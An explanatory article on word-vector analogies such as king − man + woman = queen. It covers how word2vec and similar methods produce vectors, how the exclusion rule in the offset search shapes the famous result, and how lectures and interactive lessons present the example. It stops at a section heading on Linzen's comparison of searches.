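# Word-vector analogies such as king − man + woman = queen, as taught and as tested

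## Word vectors and the 2013 result that made the example famous

A word vector (or word embedding) is a list of numbers that a model learns for a word from the text around it. The list usually has a few hundred entries, which are the word's coordinates in a space with that many dimensions. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "Spain" and "Belgium", end up near each other. In 2013 researchers at Microsoft and Google reported that the vectors also capture relationships between words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

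The example soon became a favourite way to introduce the idea that a neural network can store meaning as geometry. Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, a column on why some papers are cited so often, called the analogy the hook that drew people to Google's software. Church added that a hook need only be promising, and that a fully convincing one might leave newcomers with nothing to improve. How much the example proves depends on details of the calculation that the equation leaves out.

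### Learning a vector from neighbouring words

The simplest word vectors are lists of counts. For each word, a program counts how often every other word occurs within a few places of it. These vectors have hundreds of thousands of entries, nearly all zero. The program word2vec, which Google released in July 2013, produces much shorter vectors using a prediction task.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) described two versions of the task. In the first, the continuous bag-of-words model, the program averages the vectors of the words on either side of a gap (four before and four after worked best) and tries to predict the missing word. In the second, skip-gram, the program is given one word and tries to predict the words around it. For each position in the text, it draws a random number between 1 and 10 and takes that many words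 on each side as the right answers, so close neighbours are used in training more often than distant ones.

Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, one for its role as the given word and one for its role as a neighbour. Write v(w) for the first and u(w) for the second. The model's probability that the word o occurs near the word w is

p(o | w) = exp(u(o) · v(w)) / Σ exp(u(x) · v(w)),

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and the sum below the line runs over every word x in the vocabulary. Training adjusts all the vectors to make the average of log p as high as possible over the neighbouring pairs that occur in the text.

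With a vocabulary of a million words, that sum is far too slow to compute at every step. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced it with a faster method, negative sampling. Suppose the text contains "the king wore a crown". The program takes the true pair, "king" and "crown", and draws a few random words, such as "gravel", to serve as false neighbours. It then adjusts the vectors slightly to raise u(crown) · v(king) and lower u(gravel) · v(king). Between 5 and 20 false neighbours per true one worked well for small collections of text, and 2 to 5 for large ones.

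Repeated over billions of words, these nudges bring together the vectors of words that appear in similar contexts. "King" and "queen" both occur near "crown" and "throne", so training moves their vectors closer together. The program learns only from the text, with no labels for which words are royal or female. People download and use the v-vectors that remain at the end. These are static vectors, which stay the same wherever a word occurs, so "bank" has one list of numbers for both the riverside and the lender. Today's language models compute contextual vectors, which change with the surrounding text.

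### Similarity, offsets and directions

To compare two words, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and it takes no account of how long they are. On the project page for Google's *word2vec*, a sample search for the nearest words to "france" lists "spain" at 0.68, "belgium" at 0.67 and "netherlands" at 0.65.

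An offset is the difference between two word vectors. For example, woman − man gives the distance and direction from "man" to "woman". If the offsets from "man" to "woman", "king" to "queen", and "uncle" to "aunt" all pointed in the same direction, even if their lengths differed, one could reasonably speak of a gender direction in the space. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this idea to the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their vector spaces.

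An invented example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic at its cleanest. Let the first coordinate stand for rank and the second for gender:

- man = (1, 0)
- woman = (1, 1)
- king = (3, 0)
- queen = (3, 1)

Then king − man + woman = (3 − 1 + 1, 0 − 0 + 1) = (3, 1), which is the vector for queen. The offsets woman − man and queen − king are both (0, 1), so the four points are the corners of a parallelogram (here a rectangle). The sum gives the fourth corner from the other three.

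Real vectors differ from these in two important ways. No single number in a list of 300 stands for rank or gender. Also, the sum almost never matches a word's vector exactly, so someone has to decide which word counts as the answer.

### The offset method and its exclusion rule

An analogy question has the form a : a* :: b : b*, read "a is to a* as b is to b*". The model case is man : woman :: king : queen, in which b* is the word to be found. The offset method forms the vector b − a + a* and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. The usual version of the method has one further condition:

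b* = argmax cos(x, b − a + a*), over all words x in the vocabulary except a, a* and b.

"Argmax" means the x that gives the highest value. The condition at the end is the exclusion rule, which prevents the three input words from being the answer. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, gives the formula with and without this rule, and notes that most studies use it because the search otherwise tends to return b itself.

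Google (2013) built the rule into the scoring program that came with word2vec. The program scales every vector to length 1, forms the sum, and then goes through the vocabulary one word at a time, skipping the three input words without computing their similarity to the sum.

In the invented example above, the scaling step shrinks both man and king to (1, 0), so they cancel out and leave the vector for woman. The program still returns queen, but only because it excludes woman from the possible answers. Four words in two dimensions are too few to tell us much about real vectors, in which man and king do not point exactly the same way. Still, the example shows that the software's procedure can differ from the arithmetic taught on the blackboard, even with numbers chosen to make that arithmetic work.

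### The parallelogram of 1973

The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) had described the same geometry forty years earlier in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*. They proposed that people hold concepts as points in a space, and that the ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at the point C + B − A. Their first illustration, which resembles the example that later became famous, places eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube, with coordinates of 0 or 1, so that uncle − son + daughter = aunt.

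Rumelhart and Abrahamson based their experiments on earlier work by Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate how different 30 mammals were from one another and turned the ratings into a map with three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. They gave 35 students 30 analogy problems about these animals, each with four possible answers at varying distances from the ideal point on the map. The nearest answer received 70.9% of first choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In another experiment, they taught people three imaginary animals using only analogies, with each animal defined by a point on the map. People then rated how much these animals differed from real mammals, and their ratings correlated at 0.90 or better with the distances on the map.

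So the parallelogram did describe something about human judgement, at least for mammals. But the conditions were easier than in 2013. The map came from people's own judgements of similarity and the students chose from four answers, whereas word2vec's vectors come from raw text and the search covers an entire vocabulary. In the problems that Rumelhart and Abrahamson print, the students also couldn't answer with an animal named in the question, because none of those animals were among the choices.

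Peterson, Chen and Griffiths report in *Parallelograms revisited* that the model then drew little attention until word vectors revived it. The revival seems to have been a rediscovery, since the Google paper that introduced word2vec does not cite the 1973 article. It does cite Rumelhart, but for back-propagation, the procedure used to train its networks.

### The first report, from a recurrent network

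The king and queen example first appeared in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), by Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig at Microsoft Research. Their word vectors came from a recurrent neural network, not from word2vec, and were a by-product of training the network to predict the next word in a text. This language model read one word at a time and kept a running summary of what it had read, which it used to make each prediction.

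To measure the regularity, the Microsoft group wrote 8,000 analogy questions and answered them by the offset method. Their best vectors got 39.6% right. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older technique that compresses a table of how often each word occurs in each document, got between 11% and 17%. The 39.6% was striking because nobody had trained the network on analogies, and guessing at random from a vocabulary of many thousands of words would score close to zero.

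Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, describe the questions behind that figure as entirely grammatical. They cover adjectives and their superlatives ("good" is to "best" as "smart" is to "smartest"), singular and plural nouns, possessives, and verb tenses. None of them asks for the female counterpart of a male word, so the figure does not measure performance on analogies like the famous king and queen example, which was an illustration.

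### The Google analogy test set

Mikolov moved to Google, where the second paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, supplied both the faster training methods and a broader test. This is the Google analogy test set, which became the standard way to grade word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues first drew up lists of word pairs by hand, such as 68 large American cities with their states, and then made questions by joining one pair to another. "Chicago : Illinois" and "Stockton : California" make one question between them. The result was 8,869 questions that the paper calls semantic and 10,675 that it calls syntactic, 19,544 altogether, in 14 categories. Linzen gives the number in each:

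| Category | Example pair | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | Athens, Greece | 506 |
| All capitals | Abuja, Nigeria | 4,524 |
| US cities | Chicago, Illinois | 2,467 |
| Currencies | Algeria, dinar | 866 |
| Gender | boy, girl | 506 |
| Nationalities | Albania, Albanian | 1,599 |
| Plurals | banana, bananas | 1,332 |
| Base to gerund | code, coding | 1,056 |
| Gerund to past | dancing, danced | 1,560 |
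| Base to third person | decrease, decreases | 870 |
| Adjective to adverb | amazing, amazingly | 992 |
| Adjective to comparative | bad, worse | 1,332 |
| Adjective to superlative | bad, worst | 1,122 |
| Adjective with un- | acceptable, unacceptable | 812 |

The first five rows are the semantic categories. Gender accounts for 506 questions, under 3% of the set. This is the number of questions you get by matching each of 23 word pairs with every other pair in both orders (23 × 22). Capitals and American cities make up about 85% of the semantic questions, so "semantic accuracy" on this test mostly measures geography. A model could fail every gender question and its total score would barely change.

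An answer counted as correct only if the word nearest to the computed point was exactly the expected one, so synonyms were marked wrong. Mikolov and colleagues thought this probably made a perfect score impossible, since their models had no information about how words are built. The test contained only single words, so it left out places like New York.

The group trained four kinds of model on the same text, with vectors of 640 entries. The recurrent network got 9% of the semantic questions and 36% of the syntactic ones right. An older type of network that reads a fixed number of preceding words got 23% and 53%, the continuous bag-of-words model got 24% and 64%, and skip-gram got 55% and 59%. Most of the semantic questions were about cities and countries, so skip-gram's large lead on them mostly reflects its accuracy on those topics. More text and longer vectors improved accuracy. The best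 overall result, 65.6%, came from skip-gram vectors with 1,000 entries trained on six billion words of Google News.

Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using just one, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. This gain suggests that the offsets in a category vary around a common offset and that averaging reduces some of the variation, since nine more examples would add nothing if every pair had the same offset.

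Mikolov and colleagues scored the paper's example answers, which came from the best vectors of one series, at about 60% overall. Given "France - Paris", the vectors correctly produced Rome for Italy and Tokyo for Japan. Given "Einstein - scientist", they produced "painter" for Picasso and "midfielder" for the footballer Messi. But given "copper - Cu", they produced "plutonium" as the symbol for uranium, and given "Berlusconi - Silvio", they produced "Medvedev" as Putin's first name. Both wrong answers are closely associated with the word in the question but don't have the relation that the question asks about.

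In the introduction, Mikolov and colleagues write that king minus man plus woman gives a vector "closest to the vector representation of the word Queen". Several pages later, where they explain how the search works, they add in a parenthesis that "we discard the input question words during this search". The paper therefore discloses the exclusion rule, but a reader who stops at the introduction will take "closest" to mean closest of all words.

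The follow-up paper later that year also states the result before the rule. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues open by saying that Madrid − Spain + France is closer to Paris "than to any other word vector", and mention only in the results section, again in brackets, that they discard the input words. Google's project page makes the weaker claim that the result is "close to" queen, and doesn't mention the rule. By 2016 the rule was so routine that even Church, who was writing partly to warn colleagues against trusting the analogy results too much, left it out and gave the formula as a search over every word in the vocabulary.

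Church criticised the test, whose 19,544 questions use only 905 different words, each appearing in at least two of the four positions. If the third word of a question is "Argentina", for example, the answer can only be "Argentinean" or "peso". Church built a cheat that exploited such regularities and scored 98.7%. This shows that the sample of words was so narrow that it is risky to generalise from it to analogies at large. It does not show that the 2013 scores were inflated, because the offset method does not use these regularities and searches the full vocabulary. Church also found that only two of the ten words nearest to king − man + woman were feminine and singular.

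In the follow-up paper, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues suggested that word vectors may suit linear arithmetic even when the model that produces them is not nearly linear, as skip-gram is. They noted that the vectors of recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also improved at the analogy task as their training text grew, and took this as a sign that non-linear models too have "a preference for a linear structure". They inferred this from a trend in test scores and did not measure the geometry directly, but their suggestion is an early form of the linear representation hypothesis.

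### The same search as a sum of similarities

A year later Levy and Goldberg made the procedure a good deal less mysterious. They named the offset method 3CosAdd, and showed that when all word vectors have length 1, as they did in the Microsoft group's experiments, the method picks the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*).

The cosine between x and b − a + a* is their dot product divided by the length of b − a + a*. The dot product splits into the three terms above, and the length is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one ranks first. For king − man + woman, the method searches for a word that is similar to "king", similar to "woman" and dissimilar to "man".

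Put like that, "queen" is a much less surprising answer. It is the name of a royal woman, and one would expect it to be near both "king" and "woman" in any space that groups related words, whether or not the four words form anything like a parallelogram. (Why the offsets should be roughly parallel at all is a separate question, which later theory took up.)

Levy and Goldberg also tried a search that uses direction alone. It picks the x for which x − b points most nearly the same way as a* − a, however far x is from b. With word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, the offset method answered 62.7% of the Google questions correctly, and the direction-only search answered 14.5%. For man : woman :: king : ?, they explain, such a search is likely to find something feminine but not necessarily royal. This is a harsh test of parallel offsets because any word in a large vocabulary can be picked if it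 lies in the right direction, even if it is far away, so the low score does not prove that the offsets fail to line up. The result does show that much of the offset method's success comes from favoring nearby words. In a different test, which supplied a short list of word pairs to rank, the candidates were already close to the right answer, and direction alone did better than the offset method, by 44.8% to 38.5%.

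Writing the method as a sum also brings out a weakness, which is that one large term can drown the other two. Levy and Goldberg's example is London : England :: Baghdad : ?, where the answer should be Iraq. The method returned Mosul, another Iraqi city. With vectors made from counts, Mosul's similarity to Baghdad was 0.244 and Iraq's only 0.206. Similarity to England, which also counts in a word's favour, was 0.031 for Mosul and 0.049 for Iraq. Similarity to London, which counts against it, was 0.031 for Mosul and 0.038 for Iraq. Mosul therefore won by 0.244 to 0.217. Iraq is more like England than Mosul is, both being countries, but that difference is tiny beside Mosul's greater closeness to Baghdad. Their remedy, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides where the original adds and subtracts:

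cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + ε),

with ε = 0.001 to prevent division by zero. (Since cosines can be negative for learned vectors, they first shift these onto a scale from 0 to 1.) Multiplication gives weight to proportional differences, so a small similarity that is half as large again counts for something. Iraq now scores 0.259 and Mosul 0.236. On the Google test set the change raised the accuracy of the word2vec vectors from 62.7% to 66.7%, and on the gender category they reached 76.5%.

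Many of the remaining errors repeated the same wrong word across questions. "Fresno" appeared 82 times as a wrong answer to questions about American cities. Wrong words that appeared ten or more times within a category made up 39% of the word2vec vectors' mistakes. These errors seem more like the results of a search that returns the most typical member of a group than near misses by a method that has found the right offset.

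The paper's more surprising result came from an older kind of vector, built without a neural network. Levy and Goldberg counted the words that occur within two places of each word and weighted each count by how far it exceeds what chance would produce. With the original offset method, these count vectors scored 45.1% on the Google test set, well behind word2vec. With 3CosMul they scored 68.2%, slightly ahead of word2vec. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the network's achievement is to preserve, in a few hundred numbers, patterns already present in the record of which words occur near which, not to discover the analogies.

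Another advantage of count vectors is that people can read them. The vector for "king" draws on 51,409 different contexts, and the three with the most weight are fragments of monarchs' names, including Tut and Adulyadej. Levy and Goldberg multiplied the vectors for "woman" and "queen" entry by entry to see what the two words have in common. The highest-scoring contexts were largely the names of queens and other historical women, while the shared contexts that appeared most often in the text were female pronouns and ordinary women's names. In these vectors, at least, the gender the two words share is represented by a long list of contexts in which both appear.

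## What 3Blue1Brown and other explainers show learners

Many newcomers meet the king and queen example in a video, a lecture or an interactive web page, long before they see the papers. Some of these lessons compute the answer from real vectors, while others use word positions chosen by hand. Few mention the exclusion rule, which prevents the input words from being returned as the answer.

### The 3Blue1Brown lesson

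Grant Sanderson's YouTube channel, 3Blue1Brown, explains mathematics with animations. In April 2024 its series on deep learning reached transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. The written version of that chapter, *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), introduces word vectors because a transformer's first step is to look up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. In GPT-3, the lesson's running example, the lookup table has 50,257 columns of 12,288 numbers each, or about 617 million of the model's 175 billion weights.

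Nobody can picture 12,288 dimensions, so Sanderson's animations show the words projected onto a three-dimensional slice through that space. He compares this to projecting the points of an ordinary three-dimensional space onto a flat slice.

The vectors in the animations come from what the written lesson calls "a simple word-to-vector model", not from GPT-3. In the video, transcribed in Curatube's *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, Sanderson adds that this model is not a transformer but is enough to illustrate the idea. The written lesson omits that remark and gives GPT-3's dimensions only a few lines before the pictures, so a reader could easily think the pictures show GPT-3's vectors.

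The first demonstration is a search for the words nearest to "tower", all of which have something tower-like about them. This shows that nearby words have related meanings, but does not yet show anything about directions.

For gender, Sanderson draws the offset from "man" to "woman" as an arrow and observes that it is very similar to the arrow from "king" to "queen". Someone who didn't know the word for a female monarch could therefore find it by adding woman − man to "king" and looking for the closest word. Sanderson qualifies this with "At least, kind of", as "queen" lies a little farther off than the arrow would suggest in the model behind the animation. Sanderson guesses that this is because people do not use "queen" merely as the feminine of "king". That is plausible, since the word can also refer to a rock band, a bee or a chess piece, but the lesson doesn't test it. Sanderson says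 family relations illustrate the idea better.

Sanderson is unusually frank in telling learners that the four words don't form an exact parallelogram. However, he leaves out the rule that excludes the input words from the search. This is a separate issue, because "queen" could be some way from the computed point and still be the closest word to it, or it could rank behind one of the input words. Read literally, his instruction to search for the closest word allows "king" as an answer.

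The next example is Italy − Germany + Hitler, which gives something very close to Mussolini. Sanderson suggests that it is as if the model had learned to associate some directions with being Italian and others with the leaders of the Axis powers. Levy and Goldberg's version of the formula allows a more ordinary explanation, because it selects a word that is similar to "Hitler", similar to "Italy" and dissimilar to "Germany". An Italian dictator allied with Hitler fits that description in any space that groups related words, even one without a consistent Italian direction. The same explanation applies to an example that appears only in the video, in which adding the difference between Germany and Japan to "sushi" lands, in some models, very close to "bratwurst".

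### A better test in the same lesson

In the lesson's last demonstration, Sanderson takes the offset cats − cat as a possible "plurality" direction and computes its dot product with the vectors of various singular and plural nouns. The plurals consistently score higher. The words "one", "two", "three" and "four" also give increasing values, as if the direction measured how plural each word is.

Here the direction comes from one pair of words and the test uses others. There is also no search for a nearest word, so nothing depends on which words the software allows as answers. Let s and p be the vectors for the singular and plural of some other noun. The plural scores higher when

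(cats − cat) · p > (cats − cat) · s,

which is the same as

(cats − cat) · (p − s) > 0.

The second line means that the two offsets are less than 90 degrees apart, which is a much weaker condition than being parallel. If the offsets were unrelated, a single pair would still pass about half the time. The evidence comes from testing many pairs, since ten independent pairs would all pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. Sanderson doesn't say how many nouns he tested, so the strength of the result is hard to quantify, but a direction that sorts nouns it was not built from is the kind of thing the lesson was meant to show.

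The number words are weaker evidence. Four words fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. "One" also goes with singular nouns and the other three with plurals, which alone might put "one" at the bottom. "Two", "three" and "four" would then fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

The lesson then returns to transformers. Sanderson explains that a vector that starts out as "king" can pass through the network and end up pointing in a direction that encodes a king of Scotland who murdered his predecessor and is being described in Shakespearean language. The arithmetic with static vectors prepares the viewer for this picture of contextual vectors, in which the network moves a vector and each movement adds meaning. The king − man + woman example does not establish whether transformers work this way, because its vectors came from a different kind of model.

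### Two lectures at Stanford

CS224N, Stanford's course on language processing with deep learning, has presented the example in two quite different ways. In the opening lecture of the 2021 course, *Intro & Word Vectors*, Christopher Manning ran it live (Manning, 2021). He used Gensim, a free Python library for working with word vectors, to query 100-dimensional vectors that a Stanford group had made in 2014 with GloVe. GloVe learns from counts of which words occur together.

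Manning's demonstration began with the words most similar to "croissant", which included "brioche", "baguette" and "focaccia". He then tried analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to", the program returned "queen". When he reversed the analogy to "king is to man as queen is to", it returned "woman".

Getting the reversed question right is not a fully independent success, because it uses the same four vectors. The competing words differ, but the computed point is exactly as far from the expected word as before, since both distances measure how far the four words are from forming a parallelogram.

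Manning told the class that one "freakish example" would not be very impressive, and went on to give others. Australia is to beer as France is to "champagne", pencil is to sketching as camera is to "photographing", and tall is to tallest as long is to "longest". A question about American presidents produced "Nixon" as the counterpart to Reagan. Manning let the students decide whether that was a good answer, though it is hard to say what would have counted as a wrong one. The demonstration shows that the method often returns something apt across several kinds of relation, but it doesn't measure the success rate. Manning acknowledged that the method was not perfect, but concluded that the model "knows a lot about the meaning and behavior of words".

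During this demonstration Manning did not mention that the software was dropping the input words. He gave his clearest account of what the vectors lack afterwards, when answering questions. He explained that opposites such as "tall" and "short" end up close together because people use them in the same kinds of sentence, and that the vectors capture the difference between "great" and "terrible" very badly for the same reason. Another student asked whether the offset for "ruler of" would resemble the one for "CEO of". Manning knew of no research on this but thought it would be easy to check.

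The second lecture in the 2026 edition of the course, Yang's *Word Vectors* (2026), presents analogies as one way to evaluate a set of vectors. The slide includes the line "Discarding the input words from the search (!)". The lecture also raises a problem that the popular lessons leave out: a model might contain the information about a relation in a nonlinear form. The offset method would then miss it, and a low score would reflect the limits of the method more than those of the model. Yang also warns that it is unclear whether quick tests of this sort are helpful until someone has shown that their scores correlate with performance on a real task.

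Manning's lecture was meant to give a class its first sense of what word vectors can do. Yang's explained how to evaluate them, and an evaluator has to consider which answers the search allows.

### What gensim does with the input words

A student who wants to repeat Manning's demonstration can do so in one line. The usual call asks for the words most similar to the positive words "woman" and "king" and the negative word "man". The function behind it, most_similar, then works as follows:

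1. It scales the vectors for the three words to length 1.
2. It adds the two positive vectors, subtracts the negative one, and rescales the result.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between this result and every word in the vocabulary.
4. It takes the 13 words with the highest similarity, ten for the answer and one extra for each input word.
5. It deletes any input words from the list and returns the first ten that remain.

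Because of the extra words in step 4, the student always gets a full list of ten, with no gap where "king" might have been. Gensim's source code has the comment "ignore (don't return) keys from the input" at this point, but the function's help text does not mention the exclusion. The help text describes how positive words count towards the similarity and negative words against it, and notes that the method corresponds to the scripts in the original word2vec. Those scripts also excluded the input words.

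Excluding the input words makes sense when the same function is used to find the neighbours of a single word. The word most similar to "croissant" is "croissant" itself, with a cosine of 1, which is not a useful result. In an analogy question, though, the input words are strong candidates for first place, so removing them can change the answer.

The rule also does not apply in some cases where a student would expect it to. The function removes input words only if it received them as words. If the student works out king − man + woman by hand and passes in the resulting vector, the input words can appear in the results. They can also appear if the student uses an index, a data structure for finding near neighbours quickly, because the function then returns the index's list unfiltered. And if the student asks for the similarity of every word in the vocabulary instead of a top ten, the output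 includes the scores for "king", "man" and "woman".

So two calls that look like the same calculation can give different lists. On the programming forum Stack Overflow, a user called Peyman noticed a similar discrepancy between the built-in function and the hand arithmetic. Even the score for "queen" differed, at 0.713 in one and 0.732 in the other. The person who replied pointed to step 1, since Peyman's calculation had used vectors that were not scaled to length 1. That explains the different scores, but a student who corrects the scaling and then searches with the finished vector will still find input words in one list and not in the other.

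An older edition of Gensim's documentation gives king − man + woman as an example query, with "queen" ranked first at a cosine similarity of 0.509, or an angle of about 59 degrees. The similarity would be 1 if the four scaled vectors formed an exact parallelogram. The same list of examples gives the similarity of "woman" and "man" as 0.737, or about 43 degrees. In this example, the computed point was at a wider angle from "queen" than "man" was from "woman", and "queen" came first because every other permitted word was farther away.

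### An essay on why it works

Most lessons present the arithmetic as a surprise and don't explain it. Piotr Migdał's essay *king - man + woman is queen; but why?* (2017) tries to explain it from word counts. If "nice" appears about twice as often near "puppy" as near "dog", and dog is to puppy as cat is to kitten, then "nice" should also appear about twice as often near "kitten" as near "cat". For every other word, too, the ratios for the two pairs should be about the same. Migdał shows that, if this holds, the offsets between the vectors are equal. He calls this starting point a "questionable assumption" and defends it only as the best one can do with such probabilities. He also notes at the end that the concept of a linear space of meaning is disputed, and his reading list includes Linzen's paper on the problems with analogy tests.

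The essay doesn't give the exclusion rule, but it links to Linzen, who does. The essay's companion, Word2viz, is an interactive page by Julia Bazińska, then Migdał's student, where people can plot words they choose. Unlike a finished demonstration, it lets learners try pairs that nobody selected for them.

### Pages with hand-placed words

On some interactive pages, the maker assigns each word its coordinates instead of training a model, as in the invented example of rank and gender. The maker chooses coordinates that make the arithmetic come out right.

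*Word embeddings (Word2Vec & GloVe)*, a chapter of an online machine learning course, uses six words: king, queen, prince, princess, man and woman. Clicking on "queen" ranks the others by distance, with "princess" at 1.00, "king" at 2.00, "prince" at 2.24, "woman" at 3.00 and "man" at 3.61. Those distances fit a grid with man at (0, 0), woman at (0, 2), king at (3, 0) and queen at (3, 2). The learner then sees a cross at king − man + woman and clicks on the word closest to it. Since the cross is exactly on "queen", the answer would be the same whether or not the exercise excluded the three input words.

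The chapter is confusing about where this neatness comes from. The text beside the interactive map says "Nobody labeled those axes by hand", but the summary at the bottom says the vectors were placed by hand to make the geometry obvious, and that in real models the same arithmetic "emerges on its own, unplanned". A learner who has just watched the arithmetic land exactly on the answer has no way of knowing that the result in real models is less exact.

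microllm's *Embeddings* does better on this point. Directly under its two-dimensional map is an "honesty note", which explains that the points are in place by hand, that the analogies therefore work by construction, and that in a real model king − man + woman lands only approximately on queen. Farther down, however, a historical note credits word2vec with showing that the sum "really does land on queen". (It also credits Google with an example that first appeared in the Microsoft paper.) The page goes on to mention a transformer's contextual vectors, so the learner at least hears that static ones are not the whole story.

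Understanding Data's *Embedding space* is the most careful of the three. It is a short film with a three-dimensional model of 42 words that the learner can rotate. Its formula for analogies includes the exclusion rule, written as a condition under the "argmax". The page also says that its vectors are illustrative and that every analogy in the model scores exactly 1.00, whereas the winning word in a real model often scores only between 0.6 and 0.8. But the learner never sees a case in which the exclusion rule matters, because no input word can beat a right answer that scores 1.00.

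| Lesson | Vectors | States the exclusion rule | Failures or limits it shows | What it presents the example as showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and Sun | Real, from a simple word-vector model | No | "Queen" is farther off than expected | Directions in the space have meaning |
| Manning | Real, GloVe with 100 entries | Not in the demonstration | "Not perfect"; opposites end up close together | The vectors capture a great deal about words |
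| Yang | None, only a sketch | Yes | The test misses information that isn't linear | One way to grade word vectors |
| Migdał | None in the essay; a plotting tool goes with it | No | The key assumption is questionable | Analogies can follow from ratios of word counts |
| *Word embeddings (Word2Vec & GloVe)* | Six words, hand-placed | No | None | Analogies work as arithmetic, and real models learn this unplanned |
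| microllm | Hand-placed in two dimensions | No | Real analogies are only approximate | Relationships are directions |
| Understanding Data | 42 words, hand-placed in three dimensions | Yes, in the formula | Real scores are lower; flat pictures mislead | Directions carry meaning |

Both live demonstrations use real vectors, but neither mentions the rule that helps produce its answer. The rule does appear on one of the hand-built pages, where it isn't needed.

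### What a flat picture can hide

Nearly every lesson draws the four words as a parallelogram. When the vectors are real, the choice of how to draw them can make the parallelogram look cleaner than it is.

Three points always lie in a common plane. A fourth usually lies off it, so man, woman, king and queen are normally the corners of a lopsided pyramid with triangular sides. The amount by which they fail to form a parallelogram is itself a vector:

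d = (queen − king) − (woman − man).

If d, the difference between the two offsets, is zero, the parallelogram is exact. Drawing the words on a page means projecting each point straight onto a chosen plane, which removes any part of d at right angles to that plane. As a result, d can look shorter in the drawing than it really is, but never longer.

Adding a third coordinate to the earlier invented example shows how much this can matter:

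- man = (1, 0, 0)
- woman = (1, 1, 0)
- king = (3, 0, 0)
- queen = (3, 1, 2)

The offset woman − man is (0, 1, 0) and queen − king is (0, 1, 2), so the two arrows are about 63 degrees apart. The sum king − man + woman is (3, 1, 0), which is 1 unit from king and 2 units from queen. Its cosine similarity is also higher with king (0.95) than with queen (0.85). If a drawing shows only the first two coordinates, queen moves to (3, 1), exactly where the sum is, and the four words form a perfect rectangle. The other three words already lie in that plane, so the drawing hides the error by omitting the only coordinate in which queen differs from the sum.

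This would work for any four words, even "man", "gravel", "king" and "Tuesday", given the right viewing angle. Four points span at most three dimensions, and d takes up one of them. The other two form a plane at right angles to d. Projected onto that plane, the four points always form a parallelogram, which in special cases collapses into a line.

Projecting points straight onto a plane keeps parallel lines parallel, so a true parallelogram looks like one from every angle, unless the viewer sees it edge-on. A lopsided figure is therefore good evidence that the offsets differ, while a tidy one is weak evidence that they match, because the projection can hide a difference. This supports Sanderson's caveat, since if Sanderson judged from the animation that "queen" was too far off, the real gap is at least as large as the one on the screen.

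A three-dimensional slice is better than a plane because it can hold four words without distortion, provided it passes through all four. But a screen is flat, so the viewer sees the slice in only two dimensions from any one camera angle. Rotating the view helps, because four words that look like a parallelogram from only one angle stop looking like one as the view turns.

Some teachers do warn that two-dimensional pictures of word vectors can mislead. Manning told students that such a picture of a 300-dimensional space loses almost all the information in it and pushes together things that don't belong together. The University of Illinois' *vector semantics* course notes include a neat two-dimensional map of words, but say that getting a picture that clean would take "a lot of massaging". Understanding Data demonstrates the problem by flattening a single axis of its model. Every capital then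 lands on its country and every queen on her king, even though king and queen are 44 degrees apart in the full model.

Some word maps are made with a popular technique called t-SNE instead of a straight-line projection. t-SNE bends the space to try to keep near neighbours together, and it doesn't preserve parallel lines. A parallelogram on the map may therefore not exist in the original vectors, and one in the original vectors may not appear on the map.

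Migdał suggests projecting words onto an offset such as she − he, and Word2viz lets people choose their own projections. A plot along the she − he axis shows how far each word lies towards "she" or "he". If "king" and "queen" are as far apart along that axis as "man" and "woman", the offsets agree along it, but they may still differ in all the directions that the plot leaves out.

### The explainers' case

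Teachers have good reasons to use the example. It takes one line, needs no technical vocabulary, and has an answer that everyone can guess. It also introduces the idea that the difference between two vectors can mean something, which learners need to follow Sanderson's later explanation of transformers. The plural test supports that idea for real vectors, as does the improvement Mikolov and colleagues got from averaging the offsets of several pairs. A lesson that stated every qualification first might lose its audience before it reached the subject of Sanderson's next chapter, attention, which is the part of a transformer that lets words affect one another's vectors.

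Simplified coordinates are defensible too. Understanding Data explains that it built its vectors by hand so that the geometry would still hold when drawn. A simplified diagram that is labeled as such can teach the idea of an offset better than a projection of real vectors whose maker chose the angle.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse for omitting the exclusion rule. Yang stated it in one line on a slide, and Sanderson's caveat about "queen" was longer than that. The rule matters only when someone teaches that a search over the whole vocabulary returns "queen". Sanderson's plural test involves no such claim and takes about as long to explain.

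## What the arithmetic returns when the input words are allowed

With Google's vectors trained on Google News, the word closest to king − man + woman is "king". Thormeyer (2021), in *How do I subtract and add vectors with gensim KeyedVectors?*, told the Gensim mailing list that the built-in function returned "queen", with a similarity of 0.712, while a search with the vector calculated by hand returned "king", with 0.799. The results differ because only the built-in function excludes the input words.

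Huber (2019) complained on the Netherlands eScience Center blog that the famous example works only with "some cheating". Whether excluding the input words is cheating depends on what the example is supposed to prove. To find out whether "king" is an odd result for one question or the usual failure, researchers have run whole sets of analogy questions as an unconstrained test, which is the same search with the input words allowed as answers.

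### Linzen's comparison of searches

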